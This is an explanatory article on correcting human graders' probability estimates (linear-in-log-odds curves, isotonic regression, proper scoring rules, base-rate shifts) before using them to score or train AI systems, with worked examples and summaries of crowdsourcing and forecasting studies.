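# Recalibrating Human Graders' Probabilities Before Using Them to Score AI Systems

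## How graders' probabilities enter the score of an AI system

Recalibrating graders' probabilities means correcting people's estimates of how likely something is to be true before using them to help score an AI system. A grader is anyone who labels, rates or scores a system's output, such as a crowdworker, a doctor who reads medical advice or a mathematician who checks a proof. Most graders give a label ("correct") or a rating (4 out of 5), but some evaluators ask for a probability from 0 to 1. People are often bad at estimating probabilities. Forecasting researchers, who have collected such estimates for decades on weather, elections and wars, have three main ways of adjusting them. They can fit a recalibration curve, which replaces each stated probability with a corrected one. They can extremize, which means pushing the average of several people's probabilities away from the middle of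 the scale. They can also weight people by track record, so that those who were right more often in the past count for more.

Suppose an AI system answers a chemistry question, and five graders estimate the probability that the answer is correct as 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, for an average of 0.74. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people for estimates like these after showing them answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, models now long out of date. On multiple-choice questions, people overestimated the probability and barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Recalibration can correct the overestimation, but it can't improve how well the estimates separate right answers from wrong ones.

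### From a probability to a score

The simplest thing to do with the five numbers is to turn them into a label. An evaluator picks a cutoff, say 0.5, and counts the answer as correct if the number lies above it. All five graders land on the same side, so the system gets a full point, and nothing in the score shows that one of them had real doubts. Put the cutoff at 0.75 and the average of 0.74 turns the same answer into a failure. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, treat the cutoff as a policy choice. Their example is Civil Comments, a set of online comments with toxicity ratings, whose makers put it at 0.5. (What they cut is the share of raters who called a comment toxic, not a probability that any one rater stated, but the arithmetic is the same.)

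An evaluator can also keep the graders' probability and penalize the system according to how far its own probability for the same claim is from theirs. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* with everyday inferences, such as whether an accident on the highway made traffic worse than usual. They collected 25 to 30 human likelihood ratings for each of 210 inferences and asked eight reasoning models for 30 ratings per inference. They compared the two sets of ratings using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set would have to move to become the other. For the five chemistry graders, a system that always answers 0.95 is at a distance of 0.21. A system that always answers 0.74 matches their average but is still 0.088 away, because its answers have none of their spread. Kamath and colleagues found that the models'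 ratings were close to people's on the very likely and very unlikely inferences. Unlike a new group of human participants, the models were far off on inferences in the middle of the scale, where they rarely gave ratings.

The evaluator can also use the probability itself as the grade or training reward, so an answer given a probability of 0.74 earns 0.74 of a point. The score then reflects the graders' uncertainty, but also their biases. If all the graders' probabilities on a test are 0.1 too high, the system's average grade is 0.1 too high. With a cutoff at 0.5, the same bias would affect only answers whose probability should have been between 0.4 and 0.5.

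Such choices can decide which system ranks first. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial language models as automatic judges of toxicity. The judge that ranked best under common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one they picked with a method that allows a comment to have more than one reasonable rating.

### Calibration, resolution and the scoring rules

Judging the graders themselves requires outcomes, meaning facts that later or independently settle whether the claim was true, such as a verified solution to the chemistry question. Suppose a grader gives ten answers a 0.9 probability of being correct and another ten a 0.6 probability. Seven of the first ten turn out to be correct, as do three of the second ten.

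Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. Hers is poor, since only seven in ten of the answers she rated 0.9 were correct, and only three in ten of those she rated 0.6. Resolution is how well the probabilities separate true claims from false ones. Her resolution is better, since the answers she rated 0.9 were correct more than twice as often as those she rated 0.6. A grader who rated all 20 answers 0.5 would have perfect calibration, because ten of them were correct, but no resolution.

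The Brier score combines both into one number. For a stated probability p, it is (1 − p)² if the claim is true and p² if it is false, averaged over all items, so lower is better. A probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 when the answer is correct and 0.81 when it is wrong. The grader's average over her 20 answers is 0.275. The log score is −ln(p) if the claim is true and −ln(1 − p) if it is false. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. On a wrong answer, a probability of 0.9 scores 2.30, 0.99 scores 4.61, and 1 scores infinity, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1.

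Both are proper scoring rules, so a grader gets the best expected score by stating what she believes. If she believes 0.7 and says 0.7, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 0.9, it is 0.25, which is worse. Scoring by the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome lacks this property, because a grader who believes 0.7 would then do best by saying 1.

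Most corrections are easiest to write in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.6 has 0.41, 0.9 has 2.20 and 0.99 has 4.60. The same change in probability is a larger change in log-odds near 0 or 1, which reflects the fact that moving from 0.9 to 0.99 takes far more evidence than moving from 0.5 to 0.59. Log-odds also have no upper or lower limit, so doubling them always gives a valid probability. For example, doubling the log-odds of 0.7 gives a probability of 0.84.

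### What a correction can repair

The Brier score splits into three parts, by a formula that Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, trace to Murphy (1973):

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, the share of claims that are true. It depends on the items and not on the grader, and it equals the score of someone who states the base rate every time. For the other two parts, put together all the items on which the grader stated the same number. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated number and the share of true claims in its group. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the base rate. For the grader with 20 answers, uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, miscalibration is (0.2² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.065, and resolution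 is (0.2² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.04, which gives 0.275 again. (Merkle and Hartman add up the squared errors for "true" and for "false", so their values are twice as large.)

Replacing every 0.9 she states with 0.7, and every 0.6 with 0.3, reduces miscalibration to zero. Resolution doesn't change, because each group still contains the same answers with the same share correct. Any strictly increasing correction, meaning one that always turns a higher number into a higher number, preserves both resolution and her ranking of the answers. A correction that turns different probabilities into the same number would merge their groups and could lower resolution.

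| | Her own numbers | Corrected numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| Miscalibration | 0.065 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Brier score | 0.275 | 0.21 |
| AI system's score, cutoff at 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| AI system's score, probability as grade | 75% | 50% |

Before the correction, this grader did worse than someone who says 0.5 to everything, although she knew something about the answers and that person knew nothing. The change in the system's score is more dramatic. Half of its answers were correct, and her own numbers put it at 100% or 75%, depending on the route. A system that had to match her own numbers would also lose points for stating 0.7 and 0.3, which are the right ones. After the correction both scores in the table come out at 50%, though the labels are still wrong for six of the 20 answers. (The correction is this good only because it uses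 the outcomes of the very answers it corrects. A fitted curve has to work on new ones.)

The guarantee about order applies only to a single grader's probabilities. Averages across graders can change order even if every grader gets the same correction. Suppose two graders both give answer A 0.7, but give answer B 0.5 and 0.95. B has the higher average, 0.725 to 0.70. If the correction lowers 0.7 to 0.65 and 0.95 to 0.75 but leaves 0.5 unchanged, A has the higher average, 0.65 to 0.625.

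No increasing correction can supply resolution that a grader lacks. In the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, the chance that people gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one was about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. For the models' own internal probabilities, it was 0.75 to 0.78. A perfect correction curve for these people would move nearly all their probabilities towards the base rate. The evaluator would then know roughly how often the model is right overall, which the outcomes used to fit the curve had already shown, and almost nothing about any single answer.

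### Why ask for probabilities instead of labels

The usual argument for asking graders for probabilities instead of labels is that labels discard information. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, describe an image that every annotator thinks is 51% likely to show one thing and 49% likely to show another. If asked for a label, they would all name the same class, and a near tie would look like certainty. Collins and colleagues showed 248 people small photographs from the CIFAR-10 image set. Each person gave a probability for the most likely class and, optionally, for the second most likely, and marked the classes that the image definitely did not show. Image classifiers trained on the averaged answers of about six people per image performed about as well as those trained on labels from about 51 people per image.

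Asking for probabilities required fewer people but took more time in total. People took a median of 32 seconds per image to give probabilities and 1.8 seconds to give a label, so six people's probabilities took 192 seconds per image and 51 people's labels took about 92. The exact probabilities may not have mattered much. When Collins and colleagues kept only the two classes each person had named and split the probability evenly between them, the classifiers did slightly worse on most measures. The researchers count this in favour of asking for probabilities, but the differences are smaller than the confidence intervals. They had also asked people to consider how 100 other crowdworkers would answer, so the probabilities are partly predictions of agreement.

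A newer study on images of digits, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026), locates the gain elsewhere. In earlier work on soft labels (probabilities over several classes, in place of one class), some of the improvement credited to soft labels may have come from correcting mistakes, because when several people look at an image again, the most popular label sometimes changes from a wrong one to the right one. Pavlovic and colleagues therefore collected about six new judgments per image, for handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and for computer-made ambiguous ones, and trained small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the soft labels. This separates the effect of relabelling (original versus majority labels) from the effect of softness (majority versus soft labels).

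On the ambiguous digits, relabelling alone added 9 to 15 percentage points of accuracy where people agreed about the image and about 1 to 4 where they did not. Soft labels added a further 4 to 7 points in both cases. On MNIST, whose labels were already good, relabelling barely changed accuracy and soft labels added 1 to 5 points. The larger benefit was in the networks' probabilities on contested images. For the most capable network on MNIST, the divergence between its probabilities and the human ones fell from 1.66 to 0.67, and repeated training runs gave more similar results. Pavlovic and colleagues call this better calibration, but it means that the probabilities better match the spread of people's answers, not how often a claim turns out true. The improvement may also not carry over to larger models or harder material.

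The same networks ranked in the opposite order when scored against a different answer key. On contested ambiguous digits, the network that learned from computer-generated labels scored 88% against the computer-generated key and 56% against the human one. The network that learned from human soft labels scored 59% and 65%, respectively.

Pavlovic and colleagues, citing research that people state numerical confidence badly, had each person answer yes, no or unsure for every digit from 0 to 9 instead of asking for numbers, then built the probabilities from those answers. Collins and colleagues agree that people have biases when they state probabilities, but argue that forcing an unsure person to pick a single label loses even more information, and that careful questioning can get usable numbers. For ten digits, yes/no/unsure looks like a good compromise. For a question like "is this proof correct?",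 it gives each grader only three possible answers, so an evaluator who wants to tell 0.6 from 0.9 still has to ask for numbers and correct them.

### Why graders differ

The five graders' probabilities for the chemistry answer (0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9) don't show why the graders disagree. There are at least five possible reasons, and several can apply at once.

- Chance error: a tired or distracted grader gives a number that she would not give again tomorrow.
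- Different use of the scale: two graders are equally sure, and one writes 0.7 where the other writes 0.9.
- Different evidence or skill: one grader knows some chemistry that the others do not, or has looked something up.
- An ambiguous question: the instructions do not settle whether a right figure with a wrong unit counts as "correct", so the graders answer different questions.
- Different standards: the graders read the question alike and see the same facts, but one demands more of an answer before she calls it correct.

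*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates chance error and lack of skill with an annotator who checks the same claims twice. The annotator marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true the first time and false the second. They mark a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures false both times because they lack medical knowledge. Averaging over more people cancels out chance errors like the one about Venus, but not errors caused by a gap in knowledge that most of them share.

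Forecasting researchers break down error in a way that partly matches this list. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), for example, splits differences in Brier score into bias, information and noise. It leaves out ambiguous questions and different standards, which makes sense for forecasting because a good question comes with a rule for settling it once the outcome is known. No such outcome settles whether a chatbot gave adequate mental-health advice. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), one of three raters scored the AI's handling of boundaries and disclaimers 1.7 points below another on a five-point scale. The lower-scoring rater was consistent but had a different idea of what adequate boundary-setting is.

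Each adjustment from forecasting suits only some of these reasons. A recalibration curve is meant for differences in how graders use the scale, and even then, whether to apply one is a judgment call. Kamath and colleagues refused to rescale their participants' ratings because someone who never goes above 95 out of 100 may mean those ratings literally. Extremizing is meant for graders with different evidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) gives the example of a coin that initially has a one-half chance of being two-headed. Two forecasters each see one flip come up heads, so each reports a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. The best combined answer is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different flips, but their reports are identical in both cases. Track-record weighting is meant for differences in skill, including how well graders avoid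 random slips.

These adjustments are not meant to fix ambiguous questions or differences in graders' standards. An evaluator who applies them anyway will still get a tidier number, because a strict grader can look the same in the data as one who favours the low end of the scale, and telling them apart takes separate tests. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) makes a similar argument about labels. Retraining or removing annotators helps when they did not follow the instructions, but ambiguous instructions need rewriting. The paper cites a study of annotation managers who treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, when the task was the more likely cause.

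## Recalibration curves for a single grader

To draw a grader's recalibration curve, an evaluator needs a calibration set, which is a set of items that the grader has given probabilities for and whose outcomes the evaluator already knows. If the set has only a few dozen items, the grader may have said 0.8 only twice, which is too few to estimate how often an outcome happens when she gives it a probability of 0.8. Evaluators therefore usually assume a simple shape for the curve and fit it to all her answers at once.

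### The slope and the intercept

The most common shape is the linear-in-log-odds function, or LLO function. It takes the log-odds of the stated probability p, multiplies them by a slope α and adds an intercept β. The result is the log-odds of the corrected probability f:

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α × ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

The slope corrects overconfidence when it is below 1 and underconfidence when it is above 1. For example, a probability of 0.8 has log-odds of 1.39. A slope of 0.5 halves the log-odds to 0.69, a probability of 0.667, and a slope of 2 doubles them to 2.77, a probability of 0.941. The intercept corrects a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. An intercept of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 whatever probability the grader gave, which helps if hers are generally too low.

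| Slope | Intercept | 0.2 becomes | 0.5 becomes | 0.8 becomes | Unchanged point | Point that becomes 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.5 | 0.941 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.576 | 0.731 | 0.845 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.155 | 0.269 | 0.424 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.084 | 0.269 | 0.595 | none | 0.731 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

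If the slope α isn't 1, the curve leaves one probability between 0 and 1 unchanged. Its log-odds x satisfy αx + β = x, so x = β/(1 − α). With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 1, x is 2, which is a probability of 0.881. The curve raises every probability below that and lowers every probability above it. Any slope between 0 and 1 moves probabilities towards the unchanged point, and a slope above 1 moves them away from it. If the slope is 1 and the intercept isn't zero, all probabilities between 0 and 1 move in the same direction.

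An evaluator who turns probabilities into labels should care more about the number that the curve turns into 0.5. That number is 1/(1 + e^(β/α)), and its log-odds are −β/α. *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for the point that the curve moves numbers towards or away from, but the formula is correct for that point only when the intercept is zero. For one grader with a positive slope, correcting her numbers and cutting at 0.5 gives the same labels as moving the cutoff for her original numbers to 1/(1 + e^(β/α)), so the correction changes none of her labels if her intercept is zero.

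The grader from the previous section, whose 0.9s should have been 0.7 and whose 0.6s should have been 0.3, has a slope of 0.95 and an intercept of −1.23. She is too generous, but she isn't overconfident in the sense of spreading her probabilities too widely. Her curve turns 0.79 into 0.5, so the answers she rated 0.6 change from "correct" to "incorrect" and those she rated 0.9 stay "correct".

### Fitting the curve

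Ordinary logistic regression fits the LLO function. The regression predicts the outcomes, coded 1 for true and 0 for false, from the log-odds of the grader's probabilities alone. It finds the slope and intercept that give the best total log score on the calibration set.

The fit also shows whether the grader knows anything. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (Guthrie and Franck, 2024) fitted the function to FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for 868 ice hockey games, and to random numbers from the same range, 0.26 to 0.77. The real forecasts got a slope of 1.40, which means they were not extreme enough. The random numbers got a slope of 0.07, which moved them all to between 0.51 and 0.56, close to the home teams' actual win rate of 0.53. Recalibrating a grader who is guessing therefore moves all their probabilities close to the base rate.

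Two kinds of data cause trouble. The first is a stated probability of exactly 0 or 1, which has infinite log-odds, so the evaluator has to replace it with something like 0.001 or 0.999. The choice of replacement affects the result. With a slope of 0.25, a zero replaced by 0.001 becomes 0.15 after correction, while a zero replaced by 0.01 becomes 0.24. The second is a calibration set in which the grader gave every true claim a higher number than every false one. The best-fitting slope is then infinite, and the curve turns all her later numbers into 0 or 1, as if she were never wrong. Guthrie and Franck ran into this in a few of their simulations, and a good grader could easily produce such a set with 20 calibration items.

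Isotonic regression requires only that a higher stated probability never gets a lower corrected one, so it doesn't assume a particular shape for the curve. Suppose a grader judges 20 claims, using each of four probabilities five times. One of the five claims she rated 0.2 is true, as are three of those at 0.4, two at 0.6 and four at 0.9. The shares of true claims are therefore 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, and the middle two are in the wrong order. Isotonic regression merges those two groups and gives both their combined share, 0.5. The corrected probabilities are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8.

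Isotonic regression can follow a grader whose habits don't fit any formula, such as one who says 0.5 whenever she hasn't really looked. But here it has erased the difference between the grader's 0.4s and 0.6s because of a one-claim gap. If one more of the 0.6s and one fewer of the 0.4s had been true, the order would have been right. And if all five claims at 0.9 had been true, her future 0.9s would become 1, and the first wrong one would get an infinite log score. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, preferred a curve with only one adjustable number, partly because flexible curves overfit small calibration sets. For yes/no questions, their curve is the LLO function with the intercept fixed at zero. Isotonic regression makes more sense with hundreds of calibration items per grader, which few evaluators have.

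### Two experiments with blood cells

Epping and colleagues tested the LLO function on people who judged whether a photograph of a white blood cell showed a blast, an immature cell whose presence can indicate leukaemia. For their first experiment, they recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, nearly all of them presumably new to the task, and dropped the fastest and slowest 5%, which left 360. Each person studied labelled examples, practised on 24 images with feedback, and then gave a probability that each of 120 more showed a blast, without feedback. Twenty of the 120, half of them blasts, came from a calibration set. The researchers fitted a separate curve to each person's answers on those 20 and applied it to that person's other 100 answers.

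The novices were overconfident. When they gave a 0% chance of a blast, 28% of the images showed one, and when they gave 100%, only 68% did. Most of the fitted slopes were between −1 and 1, and the corrected probabilities were much closer to the true frequencies. With a cutoff at 50%, individual accuracy rose only from 65.3% to 65.4%. This is expected because the intercepts were centred on zero, and a correction without an intercept does not change a grader's labels unless it reverses them.

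Correcting each person's probabilities did improve the crowd's labels. Epping and colleagues averaged the roughly 74 probabilities for each image and called it a blast if the average was above 50%. Making the correction before averaging raised the accuracy of these labels from 81.6% to 85.1%, and from 73.5% to 77.8% with only five randomly chosen judgments per image.

The correction raised accuracy on blasts from 80.1% to 94.5% but lowered it on other cells from 83.0% to 76.3%. The crowd recognized about 34 more of the 236 blasts and wrongly flagged about 17 more of the 253 other cells. That is a good trade if missing a blast is the worse mistake, but not if the aim is to count blasts. If each image had been an AI system's answer and "blast" had meant "correct", the system's true score would have been 48.3%. The uncorrected labels would have put it at 47.4%, and the corrected ones at 57.9%.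 The correction made the labels more accurate overall but the score much less accurate, because the original errors in the two directions had nearly cancelled out.

The researchers ran the second experiment on DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Most participants who gave an occupation were medical or other healthcare students. Seventy-eight people gave probabilities and 97 others answered yes or no. The app already mixes in images with known answers to give feedback and rank the players. The researchers used the judgments on these images, an average of 111 per person, for calibration.

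| | Novices, before | Novices, after | App users, before | App users, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual accuracy | 65.3% | 65.4% | 68.7% | 68.2% |
| Crowd accuracy, all judgments | 81.6% | 85.1% | 88.3% | 96.7% |
| Crowd accuracy on blasts | 80.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Crowd accuracy on other cells | 83.0% | 76.3% | 76.7% | 94.0% |
| Crowd accuracy, five judgments | 73.5% | 77.8% | 79.5% | 83.6% |
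| Trained model, all judgments | 86.0% | 86.9% | 89.2% | 96.0% |
| Trained model, five judgments | 81.1% | 84.9% | 83.2% | 89.5% |

These users leaned towards saying "blast", possibly because medical training teaches people to fear a missed cancer more than a false alarm. Their intercepts were mostly negative, and the correction removed about three quarters of the crowd's false alarms. This time a system's score would have improved too, because the share of blasts in the labels fell from 61.7% to 52.7%, closer to the true share of 50%. Asking for probabilities helped only after the researchers had corrected them. Before that, the crowd's labels were about 88% accurate, and so were the yes/no group's majority votes.

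Epping and colleagues then trained image classifiers on the crowd's labels and tested them against the true labels of held-out images. Correcting the crowd's labels always improved the classifier, sometimes by less than it improved the labels. When all the novices' judgments were used, correction made the labels 3.5 percentage points more accurate but the classifier only 0.9 points more accurate. Classifiers trained on noisy labels were often more accurate than the labels themselves, because random mistakes partly cancel out in training. In the second experiment, five corrected judgments per image produced as good a classifier as all the uncorrected judgments, about 52 per image.

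Very few calibration judgments seemed to be enough. Among the novices, crowd accuracy was 82.6% when each curve was fitted on two judgments, 84.8% with six and 85.2% with ten. With only two, most people's slopes and intercepts landed near zero, which turns every answer into something close to 50% and practically removes the person from the vote. This is odd for a plain logistic regression, because with one blast and one other cell, anyone who gives the two images different numbers separates them perfectly, and the slope should then grow to infinity. The software presumably applied a penalty that keeps the slope and intercept near zero, as many packages do by default. An evaluator who uses only six judgments without such a penalty might see much wilder curves.

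The evidence has other limits. The researchers had registered a plan for the first experiment that focused on correcting the crowd's average, and they turned to individual curves after seeing how well those worked. They did not preregister the second experiment. Both experiments used the same 549 images, about half of them blasts. Three pathologists provided the true labels, and an image was included only if all three independently agreed on it. The pathologists considered some of these images hard, but the experiments can't show what a correction does on items where competent people disagree, which are the items an evaluator would most like to know about.

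### Why correcting individuals changes the group's label

A correction can improve a group's combined labels without making any individual grader more accurate. Suppose three graders give an answer probabilities of 0.05, 0.65 and 0.65 of being correct. The average is 0.45, so with a cutoff at 0.5 the label is "incorrect". On the calibration set, the first grader is severely overconfident and needs a slope of 0.25, while the other two need no correction. Her 0.05 becomes 0.32, which raises the average to 0.54 and changes the label to "correct", although each grader's probability stays on the same side of 0.5.

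Recalibration changes how much the grader's doubt counts. Graders who give probabilities near 0 or 1 have the most influence on an average, and overconfident graders do this more often than their accuracy justifies. Fitting a curve to each grader removes some of that influence, so it partly serves the same purpose as explicit weights based on track records.

If the evaluator gave all three graders a slope of 0.25, the average would be 0.47 and the label would stay "incorrect", so the benefit comes from correcting each grader differently. Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They had 376 people judge the same 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true, and used 600 of the claims to fit the curves. When they averaged people's log-odds without correction,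 the result was on the right side of 0.5 for about 77% of the other claims, given 50 or more ratings per claim. A separate curve for each person raised this to about 82%. One curve for the whole group gave no improvement, mostly because multiplying everyone's log-odds by the same positive number can't change the sign of their average. Only a shared intercept could have changed any answers.

### Negative slopes

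Some novices in the first blood-cell experiment got a negative slope. A slope of −0.5 turns 0.8 into 0.333 and 0.2 into 0.667, so the grader's answer becomes evidence for the opposite answer. Epping and colleagues allow this because someone who is reliably wrong is informative. A person who has mixed up the two kinds of cell, or read the scale backwards, would be a good grader once her answers were reversed.

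But 20 judgments are weak evidence that a grader means the opposite of what she says. A grader who is right 65% of the time, about the average among the novices, has roughly a 5% chance of getting fewer than ten out of 20 right. Among 360 such graders, about 19 would look worse than chance through bad luck, and reversing their answers would turn useful judgments into harmful ones. In the second experiment, where each grader made over 100 calibration judgments, only a few had negative slopes.

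An evaluator can set negative slopes to zero, so that the grader's corrected probability is always the base rate. Isotonic regression has a similar effect, since it fits a flat line to a grader who gives higher probabilities to answers that are less often correct. Flattening the curve seems like a better default for grading AI systems than reversing the grader's judgments. If she consistently rejects answers marked correct in the key, she may have misread the instructions, but she may also have a stricter idea of what "correct" means. Reversing her judgments would then record her as approving of answers she objected to. An evaluator who sees a clearly negative slope should probably ask her about it before using her probabilities.

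### Before or after averaging

When several graders judge each item, an evaluator can correct each grader's probabilities and then average them, or average first and correct the result. Turner and colleagues (2014) compared these options on forecasts from a geopolitical tournament, as Han and Budescu (2022) recount in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*. The 1,401 volunteers answered as many as they liked of 176 questions about whether an event would happen by a given date, such as whether Greece would default on its debt. Turner and colleagues fitted LLO functions on 90% of the questions and tested them on the rest, rotating the held-out questions until they had tested every one.

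| Method | Improvement in Brier score over the plain average |
|---|---|
| Average the probabilities, then correct | 21.9% |
| Correct with one shared curve, then average the probabilities | 19.7% |
| Correct with one shared curve, then average the log-odds | 26.7% |
| Correct with a curve for each person, then average the probabilities | 8% |
| Correct with a curve for each person, then average the log-odds | 28.2% |

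If all graders share one curve, correcting each forecast and then averaging the log-odds gives the same result as averaging the log-odds and then correcting, because the curve is a straight line on the log-odds scale. Turner and colleagues concluded that it is best to correct first and then average the log-odds, but the benefit came from averaging log-odds instead of probabilities. The order matters only if the evaluator averages probabilities or gives each grader her own curve. With individual curves, the corrections have to come first.

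Some of the improvement also came from the kind of question asked. Most of the events did not happen, and the shared curve for averaging log-odds roughly halved everyone's odds. This was partly a correction for dramatic events usually not happening on schedule, and that correction would not help on a set of questions where most answers were "yes".

Turner and colleagues used a hierarchical model for the individual curves because many volunteers had answered only a few questions. They assumed that people's slopes and intercepts vary around typical values, and estimated those values together with each person's own. Someone with hundreds of forecasts gets a curve that reflects mostly her own record, while someone with one forecast gets nearly the group's curve. The hierarchical model was of little benefit here. Its average score was slightly better than the shared curve's, but the shared curve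 did better on 131 of the 176 questions.

This seems to conflict with Stinson and colleagues, who found that only individual curves helped. The difference is probably due to the amount of data, since they had 600 claims with known answers for every person, while Turner and colleagues sometimes had one. The studies also used different measures, and a shared curve can greatly improve a Brier score without moving any answer across 0.5. When each grader has judged a few dozen calibration items, a hierarchical model still seems sensible, if only because it stops a few lucky or unlucky answers from producing an absurd curve.

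Correcting individual graders doesn't guarantee that their average is calibrated, so some researchers correct the average too. One reason is that graders may share a bias. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) report in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* that students missed 51.1% of blasts when only one image in ten showed one, and that majority votes among seven students missed even more. In a new field experiment on DiagnosUs, where 20% of the images showed blasts, they corrected both the individual probabilities and the crowd's average. They found that correcting the average mattered most, for errors as well as calibration.

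The pooling method can also introduce miscalibration. Singer and colleagues examined 39 sets of human labels and found that the share of votes for the winning label was usually too low as an estimate of the probability that the label was correct. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each annotator's error rates from the pattern of agreement, was usually overconfident. Vote shares differed from actual accuracy by an average of 12.0 percentage points. A one-number correction reduced this gap only to 10.6 points, but averaging the vote shares with the Dawid–Skene probabilities before correcting reduced it to 8.5.

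How far to correct a grader's probabilities depends on how they will be used. *Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems*, a companion paper by the group that ran the blood-cell experiments, found that classifiers trained on corrected probabilities instead of yes/no labels were more accurate and had uncertainty closer to that of experts. It also found a trade-off between matching human uncertainty and being well calibrated. An evaluator who wants to know how often a system is right may therefore need a different version of the same graders' probabilities than one who wants to know whether the system is unsure where people are unsure.

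### Probabilities over more than two answers

Graders sometimes spread their probability over several options, such as the five levels of a quality rating. Han and Budescu extended the one-number version of the curve to this case. The original curve leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged when there are two options, and their extension leaves 1/C unchanged when there are C options. With five options, a slope above 1 therefore raises probabilities above 0.2 and lowers those below it. If each probability were corrected separately, they would no longer add up to 1. For ordered options, Han and Budescu therefore correct the cumulative probabilities, such as the chance that the rating is 3 or lower, and then subtract adjacent values to get the probability of each level.

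The slope also shifts the whole distribution up or down the scale, because the method uses the same neutral value for every cumulative probability. In one of the paper's examples, an inflation forecaster put the median in the fifth of nine ranges, and the outcome fell in the sixth. The best-fitting slope was 0.62, which looks like a correction for overconfidence, but it also moved the median into the sixth range. An evaluator who wants to correct only overconfidence would have to check that the adjustment doesn't move the typical rating.

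They tested the method on forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment by 99 experts whom the European Central Bank surveyed between 2001 and 2017. Choosing the best slope for each forecast after seeing the outcome improved Brier scores by around half, but this is impossible in practice. They then took the slope from the most recent forecasts whose outcomes were already known, and the method still worked for the current year. The average Brier score for growth fell from 0.186 to 0.127, and about 79% of current-year forecasts across the three indicators improved. For longer horizons, the method mostly made scores worse. The score for next year's growth rose from 0.365 to 0.406, and the score for inflation the year after next rose from 0.275 to 0.365.

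## Carrying a correction over to new items and systems

Any fitted correction can fail on new items, as Han and Budescu's mostly did on longer-range forecasts. It relies on a stated probability meaning the same thing on new items as it did in the calibration set. If 70% of the answers a grader rated 0.8 in the calibration set were correct, then 70% of the new answers she rates 0.8 should be correct. An evaluator who fits the correction on one system's answers and applies it to another's has several reasons to doubt that this holds.

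### When the share of correct answers changes

Suppose half the answers in the calibration set are correct. The grader gives a high number to 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, and a low number to the rest, so her curve turns the high number into 0.8 and the low one into 0.2. She then grades 100 answers from a system that is right 90% of the time. She gives the high number to 72 of the 90 correct answers and 2 of the 10 wrong ones, so 97% of the answers with that number are correct. For 100 answers from a system that is right 20% of the time, she gives the high number to 16 of the 20 correct answers and 16 of the 80 wrong ones, so only half of the answers with that number are correct. She grades all the answers the same way, but 0.8 is too low for the first system and too high for the second.

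The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. The odds that a claim is true, given the grader's number, are the odds from the base rate multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often she gives that number to true claims than to false ones. If the likelihood ratio stays the same, only the base rate needs replacing. With π₀ as the base rate in the calibration set and π₁ as the new one:

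new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(π₁/(1 − π₁)) − ln(π₀/(1 − π₀))

A base rate of one half has log-odds of 0, so moving from it to a new base rate means adding the new rate's log-odds. The corrected probability of 0.8 has log-odds of 1.39. If the new base rate is 90%, we add 2.20 and get 3.58, a probability of 0.97. If it is 20%, we add −1.39 and get 0, a probability of 0.5. In the LLO function, this shift changes the intercept but not the slope. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the same shift for medical classifiers and notes that any error left in the curve stays the same size in log-odds, although it can grow or shrink as a probability.

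| System's true accuracy | 0.8 should become | 0.2 should become | Share of answers with the high number | Average grade without the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.69 | 74% | 64% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.06 | 32% | 39% |

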